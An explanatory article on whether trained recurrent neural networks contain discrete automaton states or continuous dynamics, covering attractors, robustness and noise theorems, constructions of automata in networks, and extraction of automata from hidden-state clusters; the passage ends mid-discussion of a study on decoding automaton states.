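# Whether recurrent neural networks learn discrete state machines or continuous dynamics that approximate them

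## What it would mean for a recurrent network to have discrete states

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it computes a new hidden state, which is a vector of real numbers, from the previous hidden state and the current input. A finite automaton also reads a sequence item by item, but it is always in one of finitely many states, and its current state and input together determine the next state. Since the late 1980s, researchers have trained RNNs on tasks that a very small automaton solves exactly. When the training works, the network may contain the automaton's states, in some sense that needs to be defined, or its hidden state may move continuously through its space and still produce the right outputs.

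The earliest artificial neural networks had discrete states by construction. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled a neuron as a unit that either fires or does not, so a network of n such units has at most 2ⁿ states and is a finite automaton. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, traces both automata theory and neural network research back to their 1943 paper. Most later networks use smooth units instead, because training by gradients needs smooth functions, so their hidden states can vary continuously.

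### The network, the automaton and the random source

The simplest standard RNN, the one that Bollig (2026) defines in *Verification of Neural Networks*, comes down to two equations:

h′ = f(Wh + Ux + b)

y = g(Vh′ + c)

Here h is the old hidden state, x the input, h′ the new hidden state and y the output. Training sets the matrices W, U and V and the vectors b and c. The function f is usually a squashing function such as tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A symbol from a finite alphabet is encoded as a vector with a 1 in the position reserved for that symbol and 0s elsewhere. More complex designs, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), replace the first equation with a longer one but still compute the new state from the old state and the input. Bollig remarks that the network can be viewed as an "(infinite) automaton", with a transition rule and all of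 n-dimensional space as its set of states.

An ordinary finite automaton has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet, a next-state rule δ that gives one new state for each pair of state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. One of Forcada's examples is a parity machine, which accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an even number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A version that prints E or O after each symbol turns 11100101 into OEOOOEEO. The strings 1 and 10101 both leave the machine in the odd state, so the same later symbols will take it through the same states after either string.

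Two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* uses this textbook definition. The minimal automaton for a task, the one with the fewest states, has exactly one state for each class of histories that lead to the same outputs for every future input. Parity has two such classes.

A recurrent network has discrete states in an informative sense when its hidden states fall into a few groups that act as the states of the minimal automaton. Having finitely many hidden states is not enough, because any network run at fixed precision meets that condition. For example, a network of 100 units that stores each activation in 32 bits has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, so it is literally a finite automaton.

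Some tasks require tracking continuous quantities even though a discrete machine generates the data. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a source that moves at random among a few unobserved states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. (These states are separate from the hidden state of a network.) Suppose the source has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.95 at each step. It emits 0 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and otherwise emits 1. An observer who initially considers A and B equally likely and sees a 0 should assign A a probability of 0.90. If a 1 follows, that probability drops to about 0.41. The observer's knowledge of the state is thus a probability that can take a great many values, even though the source has only two states. Predicting such a source is a different task from computing parity, and evidence about networks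 trained on one does not carry over to networks trained on the other.

### Fixed points, attractors and contraction

Whether a hidden state h stays constant, recovers from a disturbance or drifts away depends on the input. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) therefore treats an RNN as a collection of dynamical systems, one for each input symbol. When the network receives the same symbol at every step, it updates h by repeatedly applying a single map F.

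A hidden state h* is a fixed point of that map if F(h*) = h*. It is a stable, or attracting, fixed point if every hidden state that starts close enough to h* converges to it. The set of all hidden states that converge to h* is its basin of attraction. With a single unit, h* is stable if the slope of F at h* is smaller than 1 in absolute value, because small differences from h* then shrink at each step. If the slope is larger than 1 in absolute value, they grow. With many units, the test uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives at h* instead of the slope.

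Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor more generally, as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This set may be a single point, a cycle of points that the network visits in turn, or a line of points at which the network can rest. A line attractor corrects displacements off the line but not along it, which makes it useful for storing a quantity. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), a continuous attractor with d dimensions can hold d continuous values.

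Contraction, the shrinking of small differences between hidden states as the network runs, corrects errors but does not by itself provide memory. In a single unit h′ = tanh(0.1h + u), with input u, each step shrinks any difference between two hidden states at least tenfold. This includes differences that record what the unit saw earlier, so after a few steps the hidden state depends almost entirely on the latest inputs. To keep one bit indefinitely, a network needs two regions of hidden states with contraction inside each, and only the right input must be able to move the state from one region to the other.

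### The region condition

A precise version of "the network has the automaton's states" appears in a section of Forcada's book, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (a DTRNN is a discrete-time recurrent neural network, the kind described above). It follows the work of Mike Casey, who proved that an RNN which performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its hidden-state space in this way. The requirements are these:

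- Each automaton state q has its own nonempty region of hidden-state space, and no two regions overlap. Parts of the space may belong to no region.
- Each input symbol has its own input vector, and the output symbols have output regions that do not overlap.
- The network starts inside the region of the automaton's starting state.
- If the automaton goes from q to r on some symbol, then that symbol sends every point of the region of q into the region of r.
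- From every point of a region the network produces the output that belongs to that automaton state (or, for machines whose output also depends on the symbol, to that state and symbol).

The fourth item makes it unnecessary to test long strings one by one. The hidden state starts in the right region and each symbol carries it into the right next region, so by induction it is in the right region after a string of any length. The requirement covers the whole region, including hidden states that no input string produces. Such states normally exist, because the finite strings over a finite alphabet visit only countably many points, while a region normally contains uncountably many.

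Requiring a region of hidden states for each automaton state adds less to correct behaviour than it seems to, if a region can be any set. Suppose a network matches the minimal automaton on every string, and let the region of an automaton state q be all the hidden states the network reaches on strings that lead to q. The regions of two different states cannot share a point, because some continuation requires different outputs from the two states, and the network can give only one output for that continuation from a single point. Each input symbol also takes the region of q into the region of the automaton's next state. Tiňo and colleagues build essentially this correspondence, grouping together all hidden states that produce the same outputs for every input string. They also point out that these sets need not be open, which means that a hidden state may have hidden states outside its set arbitrarily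 close to it, and an arbitrarily small disturbance can then break the match.

The condition is meaningful because it requires the regions to have thickness. Casey's result concerns closed regions with nonempty interiors, which have room around at least some of their points. For a trained network, the useful question is whether the regions are thick enough for the errors that will actually occur.

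### A memory made of one unit

One unit with a tanh is enough to see all of this at work. Let

h′ = tanh(2h + u)

and give it three input symbols: "hold" (u = 0), "set" (u = +3) and "reset" (u = −3). The automaton it should match has two states, off and on. "Set" leads to on, "reset" leads to off, and "hold" changes nothing. The output is on if h is positive and off if h is negative.

Under "hold", the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and about ±0.958. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small departure from 0 roughly doubles at each step. At the two outer points the slope is about 0.17, so each step cuts a small error to about a sixth of its size. Starting from 0.7, repeated "hold" inputs give 0.885, 0.944, 0.955 and 0.957.

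Now take [−1, −0.7] as the region for off and [0.7, 1] as the region for on. Since tanh(2h + u) increases with h, the two ends of an interval settle where the whole interval goes:

| Input | [−1, −0.7] goes to | [0.7, 1] goes to |
|---|---|---|
| hold | [−0.964, −0.885] | [0.885, 0.964] |
| set | [0.762, 0.922] | [0.9997, 0.9999] |
| reset | [−0.9999, −0.9997] | [−0.922, −0.762] |

Every entry lies inside the region for the automaton's correct state. The tightest case is "set" applied at −1, which yields 0.762, only 0.062 inside the region's edge. If the network starts at, say, −0.958, the full condition holds, and the unit is correct on strings of every length.

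But the result depends on the choice of regions. The same network fails the check with [−1, −0.8] and [0.8, 1] because 0.762 falls outside both. A failed check rules out only the pair of regions tested, so another pair might still work.

With wider regions, the unit can absorb an error of up to 0.2, in either direction, added to the hidden state after every update. Let the regions be [−1.2, −0.3] and [0.3, 1.2]. The worst cases are "hold" applied at 0.3 and "set" applied at −1.2, and both give tanh(0.6) = 0.537. An error of −0.2 reduces this to 0.337, which is still inside the region. No run of such errors, however long, flips the stored bit. A single error large enough to carry h across 0 does flip it, because the dynamics that correct small errors then pull the hidden state to the wrong attractor and keep it there.

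With u = 0, the integrator h′ = h + u keeps its current value, so every number is a fixed point and none attracts nearby values. It can therefore store 0.30 and 0.31 as distinct values, whereas in the tanh unit both converge to 0.958. But the integrator also retains errors. An error of 0.01 per step in a constant direction adds up to 1 after 100 steps, and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 build up to a standard deviation of 0.1 over the same period. Khona and Fiete note more generally, in a footnote, that a system in which every point is neutrally stable could integrate its inputs but would have no robustness to noise.

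The two units also differ in how precisely the weight on h must be set. The integrator needs a weight of exactly 1, and at 0.99 it loses half of what it stores in about 69 steps. With these inputs, the tanh unit works as a memory at any weight strictly between 1 and 3. Below 1 the two outer attractors do not exist, and above 3 "set" no longer reliably overcomes the pull of the lower one. Khona and Fiete describe a related fragility in larger networks, where a continuous attractor depends on a symmetry in the weights and breaks up into a set of discrete attractors once that symmetry is sufficiently damaged. A network's discrete attractors may therefore be what remains of a continuous one, so finding them does not by itself show that the task required them.

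Parity needs a slightly different unit, because the symbol 1 has to swap the two regions while 0 preserves them. A single unit of the form tanh(wh + u), read out by a threshold, cannot do both, because the sign of w makes the map either increasing for all inputs or decreasing for all inputs. The unit h′ = tanh(2sh), with s = +1 for the symbol 0 and s = −1 for the symbol 1, can do both because the input multiplies the hidden state. The regions [−1, −0.7] and [0.7, 1] work again. Under a run of 0s the hidden state settles at −0.958 or +0.958, and under a run of 1s it settles into alternating between them. Tiňo and colleagues found the same two forms in the small networks they trained, with an attracting fixed point where a symbol leaves an automaton state unchanged and an attracting periodic orbit where a symbol leads through a cycle of states.

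### Four claims that often pass for one

Someone who says that an RNN "has learned the automaton" may mean any of the following.

1. The network gives the outputs that the automaton would give.
2. The network's hidden states cluster, that is, they lie in a few tight groups.
3. The hidden-state space contains regions that satisfy the region condition.
4. The automaton's states correspond to attractors, so the network corrects small errors in its hidden state.

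A network can produce correct outputs without its hidden states forming clusters. In a contrived example, a unit counts the 1s it has seen by h′ = h + x, and the output layer computes cos(πh), which is +1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones. In exact arithmetic this network gets parity right on every string, but its hidden state grows by 1 with each 1 in the input, so the states never gather into two groups. The network even satisfies the region condition if a region can have infinitely many pieces, such as all points within 0.25 of an even number for one state and all points within 0.25 of an odd number for the other.

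Hidden states can form clusters that have nothing to do with the task. The earlier forgetful unit, tanh(0.1h + u), is an example when the input u is +1 for the symbol 1 and −1 for the symbol 0. After any 1, the hidden state lies between 0.716 and 0.800, and after any 0, it lies between −0.800 and −0.716. A plot would show two separate clusters even without training, but they indicate only the last symbol. They are useless for parity because the strings 1 and 11 have different parities but end in the same cluster.

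The region condition does not guarantee error correction either. Without the tanh, the parity unit becomes h′ = sh, with s = ±1 as before. The intervals [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5] satisfy every item on the list, because input 0 maps each interval exactly onto itself and input 1 maps each exactly onto the other. The intervals have width, so a single small error does no harm, but the network never removes it, and a series of small errors will eventually carry the hidden state out of its interval. Tiňo and colleagues illustrate the same gap with the identity map, which keeps any set of points in place but attracts nothing.

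Finally, a network can have attractors and still get the task wrong. Reducing the memory unit's "set" input from +3 to +0.5 leaves its two stable fixed points under "hold" unchanged. But a string of "set" symbols now moves the hidden state from −0.958 only to about −0.80, where it settles, so the output never turns on.

Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Test strings give evidence about the outputs, but only for those strings, and plots of the hidden states give evidence about clusters. The region condition must hold at every point of a region, so testing it requires a bound on the map, like the check of interval ends above, or at least a dense sample that includes points no string reaches. Testing for error correction requires perturbing the hidden state and checking whether it returns to its course.

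### The main positions

One group of researchers holds that trained networks learn discrete state machines. C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues trained RNNs on languages that finite automata recognise, then extracted automata from the networks. Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996) supports this view with a proof that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden-state space to mirror the minimal automaton.

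John Kolen and Jordan Pollack held that a continuous system is equivalent to an automaton only once an observer has chosen how to divide its state space. Kolen attributed the equivalence to "the researcher's bias". Some researchers wanted networks to have discrete states but did not expect ordinary training to produce them. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, judged continuous hidden dynamics "not well matched" to the behaviour of a finite-state machine, and added a procedure that pulls the hidden states into clusters during training.

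A third answer is that it depends on the task, the noise and the level of description. Parity needs only two thick regions, while a network predicting a random source may have to carry a graded probability. An integrator works well as a memory until errors enter. For biological networks, *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) calls both discrete and continuous attractor networks mathematical idealisations. It considers an intermediate structure likely, one that retrieves information fairly reliably and can still change state fairly quickly. Even Kolen says the force of his objection depends on the purpose. An engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton, and then throws the network away, has little reason to care how its hidden state moved.

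## Theorems on when discrete states are required, possible or unavailable

Some theorems show that an RNN can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and others show that it can only simulate a finite automaton. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces this apparent conflict to the arithmetic that each proof assumes. If the numbers are exact reals or rationals, a hidden state can hold unlimited information, so nothing forces it to be discrete. If only finitely many numbers can be represented, every network is a finite automaton, however its hidden states behave. The theorems that matter most for trained networks assume instead that small errors disturb the hidden state at every step.

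### What robust computation requires

Casey's 1996 theorem is about networks that perform a finite-state computation robustly. In his set-up, as Tiňo and colleagues describe it, the hidden state after each update may land anywhere within a fixed distance ε > 0 of the update's exact result. Casey calls a sequence of such states an ε-pseudo-orbit. The hidden-state space contains an accept region and a reject region, both closed (they include their boundary points). The network is robust if, for every string, every ε-pseudo-orbit the string can produce ends in the correct region. Casey was motivated by rounding errors, which affect every computation on a digital computer.

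The states of the minimal automaton must then appear as separate regions of hidden states. The region for an automaton state q consists of all the hidden states that pseudo-orbits reach on strings leading to q. As in an exact network, the regions for two different states cannot overlap, because if they shared a point, some continuation from it would have to end in both the accept region and the reject region.

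If an update can produce a point, the errors can produce every point within ε of it. Apart from the starting hidden state, each region is therefore a union of balls of radius ε. Each symbol also maps the whole region of q, errors included, into the region of the next state.

A bounded space has room for only finitely many non-overlapping regions of a given minimum size. With n tanh units and errors of up to 0.2 in each, the disturbed activations lie between −1.2 and 1.2. Each state's region fills at least a box with sides of 0.4, so at most 6ⁿ regions fit. A language whose minimal machine has infinitely many states would need infinitely many regions, so under such errors an RNN can recognise only the regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata recognise.

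The same picture also implies attractors. If q loops on a symbol, that symbol's update maps the region of q into itself with a margin of ε, and repeating the update draws the whole region towards an attractor inside it. The unit h′ = sh satisfied the region condition without correcting errors, but it has no margin, so this argument does not apply to it. The attractor may contain more than one point, and the region may consist of several separate pieces. For example, a robust parity network could have ten clusters of hidden states, five for each parity.

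The result about regular languages was a corollary in the 1996 article, and its proof had a flaw. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, explains that the corollary relied on the main theorem's proof, which established more than the theorem stated. The stated theorem was not enough because a theorem about finite-state computations cannot by itself show that a computation is finite-state. The correction states the theorem in the generality that the corollary needs and proves the corollary again, with the same conclusion.

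### Building any automaton from smooth units

Casey's theorem describes robust networks without showing that every automaton has one. Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, supplied a recipe. Their network is second-order: each weight multiplies the product of a hidden unit and an input unit, so the current symbol selects which connections are active. The update is

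S′ᵢ = g(bᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ Iₖ), with g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where the sum runs over hidden units j and input symbols k, and g squashes every number to a value between 0 and 1. An automaton with n states gets one unit per state and one more for the answer. The unit of the current state should be close to 1 and the other state units close to 0.

Every weight is H, −H or 0, where the number H is the strength of the rules. If symbol k takes state j to state i, then Wᵢⱼₖ = H. If state j does not loop on symbol k, its unit has a weight of −H from itself, which switches the unit off. The answer unit has a weight of H for transitions into accepting states and −H for the others. The remaining weights are 0, and every state unit has a bias of −H/2.

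For parity with H = 8, the "even" unit starts at 1 and the "odd" unit at 0. When the network reads a 1, the "odd" unit receives an input of −4 + 8 = 4 and moves to g(4) = 0.982, while the "even" unit receives −4 − 8 = −12 and drops almost to 0. If the network instead reads a long run of 0s from the same starting values, the units settle at 0.979 and 0.021. This is the earlier tanh memory unit in other coordinates, because rescaling x to h = 2x − 1 turns the map g(H(x − ½)) into tanh(Hh/4), which is tanh(2h) at H = 8.

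H sets the gain, or how steep the response is around the midpoint. In the simplest case, the slope at the midpoint is H/4. Below H = 4, the map has one fixed point, at ½, and repeated updates shrink the difference between on and off. Above 4, it has two stable fixed points, one low and one high, with an unstable one between them.

Larger automata need more gain because inactive units never reach exactly 0, and their small outputs add up in the units they feed. Suppose N inactive units, all at the value x, feed another inactive unit through weights of H. Its next value is g(H(Nx − ½)). At H = 8, the low value settles at about 0.021 with one such unit and 0.028 with two. With four, it rises through 0.018, 0.032, 0.048, 0.078 and 0.18 to 0.86, which turns on a unit that should be off.

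Omlin and Giles prove that a large enough H prevents this for any automaton. The low stable fixed point is then an upper bound on every low signal, and a high stable fixed point is a lower bound on every high signal. If all signals satisfy these bounds at one step, they also satisfy them at the next, so the coding holds for strings of any length.

As a test, they built a randomly generated 100-state automaton into a network of 101 units and ran it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Performance improved steeply between H = 5 and H = 6, and the network made no errors above H = 6.3. The proof requires a larger H because it assumes the worst possible leak. In random automata, few states usually lead into the same state on the same symbol, and H ≈ 6 was enough at every size they tried. H has to be larger when many states lead into the same state on the same symbol.

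*Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, by Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada, expresses the same idea as a region condition, which makes it clearer how fast the gain H has to grow. They define a band of low values, a band of high values and a forbidden interval between them, then look for the smallest H that keeps every unit out of the forbidden interval. Solving their condition numerically gives an H of about 7.2 when up to two units feed the same unit, 11.5 for ten and 16.9 for a hundred. The required gain grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of units.

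Their networks also show that a stable code need not have one unit per state of the minimal automaton. The networks encode nondeterministic automata, which may be in several states at once, by letting several units be high together. For the binary strings in which a symbol at a fixed distance from the end must equal the first symbol, the minimal deterministic automaton grows exponentially with that distance, while the number of units grows only linearly. A researcher looking for a dedicated unit for each state would find none, although the network has discrete states by construction.

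### Loops, cycles and the birth of fixed points

These constructions give loops stable states by design. Tiňo and colleagues found a condition under which a trained network has them too. Suppose a network matches an automaton exactly, and the automaton has a state q that loops on the symbol x. The network's activations lie between 0 and 1, so its hidden states lie in a cube, and at each corner every unit is fully on or fully off. The theorem also assumes that the update for x sends all the hidden states equivalent to q to the same side of ½ as one corner, in every unit, and sends some of them arbitrarily close to that corner. There is then a threshold such that multiplying the weights by any larger factor gives the update for x an attracting fixed point near the corner. If the threshold is below 1, the trained network already has the fixed point.

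This result is weaker than Casey's in that its conclusion may hold only for a network with larger weights than the one actually trained. However, it does not require robustness, and it specifies what the attractor is and roughly where it lies. In the experiments, the attracting fixed points for loops did lie near corners, and a three-unit network learned a cycle of five states on one symbol as an attracting periodic orbit of period five.

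A network usually lacks these fixed points before training, so training has to create them. This typically happens through a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a small change in the weights makes two fixed points appear where there was none. A single tanh unit, h′ = tanh(2h + u), shows the mechanism as its constant input u rises from −1. Its fixed points are where the curve of the map meets the diagonal h′ = h. At first they meet only once, at a low value of h. At u ≈ −0.533 the curve also touches the diagonal at h ≈ 0.707, and as u rises further this point splits into two crossings. At u = −0.5 these are at 0.80, which attracts nearby values, and 0.59, which repels them, so the unit can now settle at a high value as well as a low one.

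With two units, the repelling partner is normally a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels along others. Tiňo and colleagues analysed pairs of units that excite themselves and inhibit each other, with each self-weight above 4 and stronger than the inhibition. The fixed points are where two S-shaped curves intersect, and larger self-weights bend the curves until they meet at new points. Attracting fixed points can lie only near the corners of the activation space. With self-weights of 8, neither unit can have an activation between 0.15 and 0.85 at an attracting fixed point.

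They followed this process in a network with three hidden units as it trained on a four-state automaton, in which the symbol a loops on every state and b moves along the chain. The network began with a single attracting fixed point for a. New ones appeared in the 53rd, 115th and 121st passes through the training data, and it ended with four, one for each loop. Small, continuous changes to the weights had therefore added discrete states at particular moments.

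### Errors without an upper limit

The results so far assume either no errors or errors with a hard limit. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) considers random noise in general and does not require perfect reliability. A network recognises a language if, for some fixed reliability margin δ > 0, it accepts every string in the language with probability at least ½ + δ and every other string with probability at most ½ − δ. Maass and Orponen showed that arbitrarily small amounts of analog noise reduce such networks to the power of finite automata. If the noise also never exceeds some small bound, the networks can still recognise all regular languages.

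Gaussian noise has no such bound, and it changes the answer. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution*, proved that networks subject to it cannot recognise even some very simple regular languages. The conference version, *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, gives the assumptions exactly:

- The hidden state x lies in a closed and bounded set Ω. At each step it becomes σ(f(x, u) + V), where u is the input symbol and V is noise, drawn independently at each step.
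- The functions σ and f can be almost arbitrary. They must be Borel measurable, which is a much weaker requirement than continuity, and the values of f must stay in a closed and bounded set.
- The noise has wide support. This means that Ω contains a target set Ω₀ whose preimage under σ has finite, nonzero volume, and that the density of V is at least some c₀ > 0 at every difference z − y, where σ(z) lies in Ω₀ and y is in the closed and bounded set that holds the values of f.

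Under the last condition, noise can move the network from any hidden state into the same target set with at least a fixed positive probability. Gaussian noise in a sigmoid network meets this condition because a Gaussian density has a positive lower bound on any bounded set.

Under these assumptions, a network can recognise a language if and only if the language consists of a finite list of strings together with all strings that have one of finitely many endings. This includes the language of strings that end with 0 but excludes the language of strings that begin with 0, although a small automaton can decide it. Parity is also excluded, because no fixed number of final symbols determines whether the count of 1s is even. The theorem holds even when the designer knows the noise and can choose the parameters of the Gaussian. Michael Rabin found the same class in 1963 for probabilistic automata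 that can jump from any state to any other.

The proof uses Doeblin's condition, under which the next hidden state always has a probability of at least c of coming from one fixed distribution, whatever the current hidden state is. In effect, the network loses its memory with probability c at each step, so the difference between the distributions produced by two different pasts is multiplied by at most 1 − c. If two strings have the same last r symbols, and r is large enough, their acceptance probabilities differ by less than 2δ. The two probabilities then cannot lie on opposite sides of the gap between ½ − δ and ½ + δ, so the network gives both strings the same answer, and that answer depends only on the last r symbols.

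The theorem's practical effect depends on c, which can be tiny. Suppose noise flips a stored bit, in either direction, with a probability of one in a million per step. The bit is still right with a probability of 99.9% after 1,000 steps, and about 57% after a million. On strings of ordinary length, the network would look like a perfect two-state machine. The theorem allows discrete states that last a long time, because it rules out only a fixed reliability on strings of every length.

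### Why finite precision settles little

Any network run at fixed precision is a finite automaton, but this may not settle whether it has learned a discrete state machine, because the automaton can have a very large number of states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, give a general limit of 2^(kD) states for a network of D units with k bits each. For 100 units of 16 bits, the limit is 2¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹.

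But this limit is the same whether or not the network has learned anything, and it hardly constrains behaviour over time. A finite machine that keeps receiving the same symbol must eventually return to an earlier state and then cycle, but under this limit it could run for 10⁴⁸¹ steps first. The count is more useful for comparing network sizes. Bergsträßer and colleagues use it to prove that transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, can describe some languages with exponentially smaller networks than RNNs need.

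The number of bits also does not determine which automaton the network is. For example, the earlier counter h′ = h + x, with parity read out as cos(πh), behaves differently in two 16-bit formats. As an unsigned integer, the count wraps from 65,535 to 0, and parity stays correct forever because 65,536 is even. In standard floating point, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so the count sticks and the network outputs "even" from then on. Both versions are automata with at most 65,536 states. The integer version, which computes parity correctly, spreads its hidden states over all 65,536 integers, with even and odd alternating, and never gathers them into two groups.

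Nowak and colleagues prove that diagonal state-space models, a family of networks with linear recurrence, cannot count modulo an even number when they use nonnegative multipliers and floating-point arithmetic, so they cannot compute parity. With unsigned-integer quantisation, the same architecture can count modulo any even number. In their algebraic account, each input string transforms the set of hidden states, and finite precision guarantees only that there are finitely many such transformations. The languages the network can recognise depend on how these transformations compose.

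They also list Omlin and Giles's article among those that appeal to finite precision without specifying the arithmetic. The omission is probably not serious for the construction itself, because its stability conditions are strict inequalities and so tolerate some rounding error. A guarantee for a particular machine would still require checking that its rounding errors are small enough.

### What training does not guarantee

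Casey's theorem applies to a network that is right on every string and stays right under errors. Training guarantees neither condition, because it only reduces the loss on a finite set of strings, most of them short. A network can do well on those strings without having the stable states the theorem describes. Omlin and Giles started by observing that trained networks get worse as strings get longer, and Carrasco and colleagues report that trained networks usually behave as finite-state machines only up to a certain string length.

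Tiňo and colleagues trained a network with only two hidden units on the four-state automaton in which the symbol a leaves every state unchanged, using strings with runs of up to five a's. The network reproduced the training set perfectly, but its map for a had only two attracting fixed points, which represented the states at the two ends of the chain. A third had appeared during training and vanished in the 322nd pass. For the two middle states, the network relied on slow motion instead. Their hidden states started close to the border between the two basins of attraction, on opposite sides of it. Under repeated a's, they moved first towards a saddle on that border and only later away from it. The outputs were still correct for eight a's after b and ten after bb, but with longer runs each middle state drifted to one of the end states.

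A network with six hidden units did well on short test strings for a harder automaton, whose seven states all loop on the symbol a. Three of the loops had attracting fixed points of their own. The other four states behaved correctly for only about 5, 8, 27 and 40 repetitions of a, and those that lasted longest ended at a fixed point that matched no state of the automaton. One can still extract a correct automaton from networks like these, as long as the extraction uses short strings.

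## Clusters of hidden states and the automata extracted from them

The oldest way to look for discrete states in a trained network is to build an automaton from its hidden states and test whether the automaton works. It often does, but some versions of the procedure would produce an automaton from any network, so how strongly a success supports the existence of discrete states depends on how the automaton was built.

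### From hidden states to an automaton

Most methods follow a pattern that Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out:

1. Run many strings through the network and record the hidden state after each symbol.
2. Divide the recorded hidden states into groups, either with a grid or with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.
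3. For each group and each symbol, find the group where the network lands next. This gives the transitions, and the network's own outputs determine which states accept.
4. Minimise the automaton by merging equivalent states.
5. Compare the result with the target automaton, or with the network's answers on new strings.

For example, the one-unit parity network from earlier, h′ = tanh(2sh), can be started at 0.7 and its activations divided into cells 0.1 wide. A run of 0s takes the hidden state to 0.885, then 0.944, then 0.955. A 1 changes the magnitude in the same way but also flips the sign. Across all input strings, the hidden state falls into five cells, three with positive values and two with negative ones. The extracted automaton therefore has five states, which minimisation merges into the correct two. A single cell covering all the activations would instead produce a one-state machine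 that gives every string the same answer.

Dividing the hidden state space into a grid is impractical for large networks because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) point out in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that the original method worked on networks with eight hidden values, while later networks have hundreds or thousands. Splitting each of 100 units into just two intervals gives about 10³⁰ cells. Clustering avoids this problem but requires choosing the number of clusters. Researchers usually choose too many, then minimise the extracted automaton to merge equivalent states.

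The third step makes a bigger assumption, that all hidden states in a group move to the same group on the same symbol. If they don't, the group is not behaving as a state. Marzouk describes two ways of building the transitions, and both return a deterministic automaton whether or not the network moves deterministically between the groups. A breadth-first search stops whenever it reaches a group it has already visited, so it takes all of a group's transitions from the first hidden state it reached there and never detects a conflict. Random sampling can detect conflicts, but it resolves them by keeping the most frequent transition. The share of sampled transitions discarded this way would be more informative about the network than the automaton is, because it measures how badly the groups fail the region condition.

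The last step involves two tests, and their results can differ. Agreement with the network shows that the automaton describes the network, and agreement with the target shows that it solves the task. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) mentions an evaluation by Wang and colleagues in which the extracted rules classified longer sequences more accurately than the networks did. An automaton that outperforms its network lacks some of the network's errors, so it doesn't describe the network exactly.

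### The first extractions and the Tomita languages

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland trained a network to predict the next symbol in strings from a small finite-state grammar. When the network had the minimal number of hidden units, its activation patterns came to correspond to the nodes of the grammar. They also noted that a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without this correspondence.

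In papers of 1991 and 1992, C. Lee Giles and his colleagues trained second-order networks on labelled strings from small regular languages, then extracted automata from the hidden states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) traces the whole family of clustering methods to these papers and calls the early attempts highly successful on synthetic data.

Much of that data came from seven languages over two symbols that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. They are still the standard benchmark.

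| Language | Strings it contains | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | 2 |
| 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | an even run of b's after every odd run of a's | 5 |
| 4 | no three a's in a row | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | number of a's minus number of b's divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any block may be empty | 5 |

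Some articles report one state fewer for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 because they leave out the dead state, which the automaton enters once no further symbols can make the string acceptable. The automata are tiny by either count, so recovering all seven is an easy test for an extraction method. Kolen's objection that the states come from the observer's choice of partition also applies to every extraction of this kind.

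### Whether clusters match the automaton's states

A researcher who already knows the minimal automaton can use a more direct test than extraction. The researcher runs the automaton and the network on the same strings, labels each hidden state with the automaton's state at that step, and checks whether hidden states with different labels form separate groups.

Muškardin and colleagues studied the hidden states of 1,350 networks trained on regular languages, including simple RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler variant of the LSTM). They first tested whether linear classifiers could separate the hidden states by automaton state. They then ran four clustering algorithms without giving them the automaton states, and checked whether each cluster corresponded to only one. In well-trained networks, the linear classifiers could separate the states, and the clusters matched them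 in most cases.

A single automaton state can be spread across several clusters. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand from known automata, and they report that such a network forms one cluster for each pair of state and symbol, so a four-state automaton over two symbols can give eight clusters. Because the latest input enters the update directly, two strings that lead to the same automaton state but end in different symbols can produce different hidden states. The extra clusters are harmless because minimisation merges them, but too few clusters would mean that the network did not match the automaton.

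In *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), Michalenko, Shah and colleagues generated about 500 random regular languages with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and trained a network on each. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They made the negative examples from positive ones, either by swapping characters until the string fell outside the language or by shuffling the string. They then trained decoders, classifiers that predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state.

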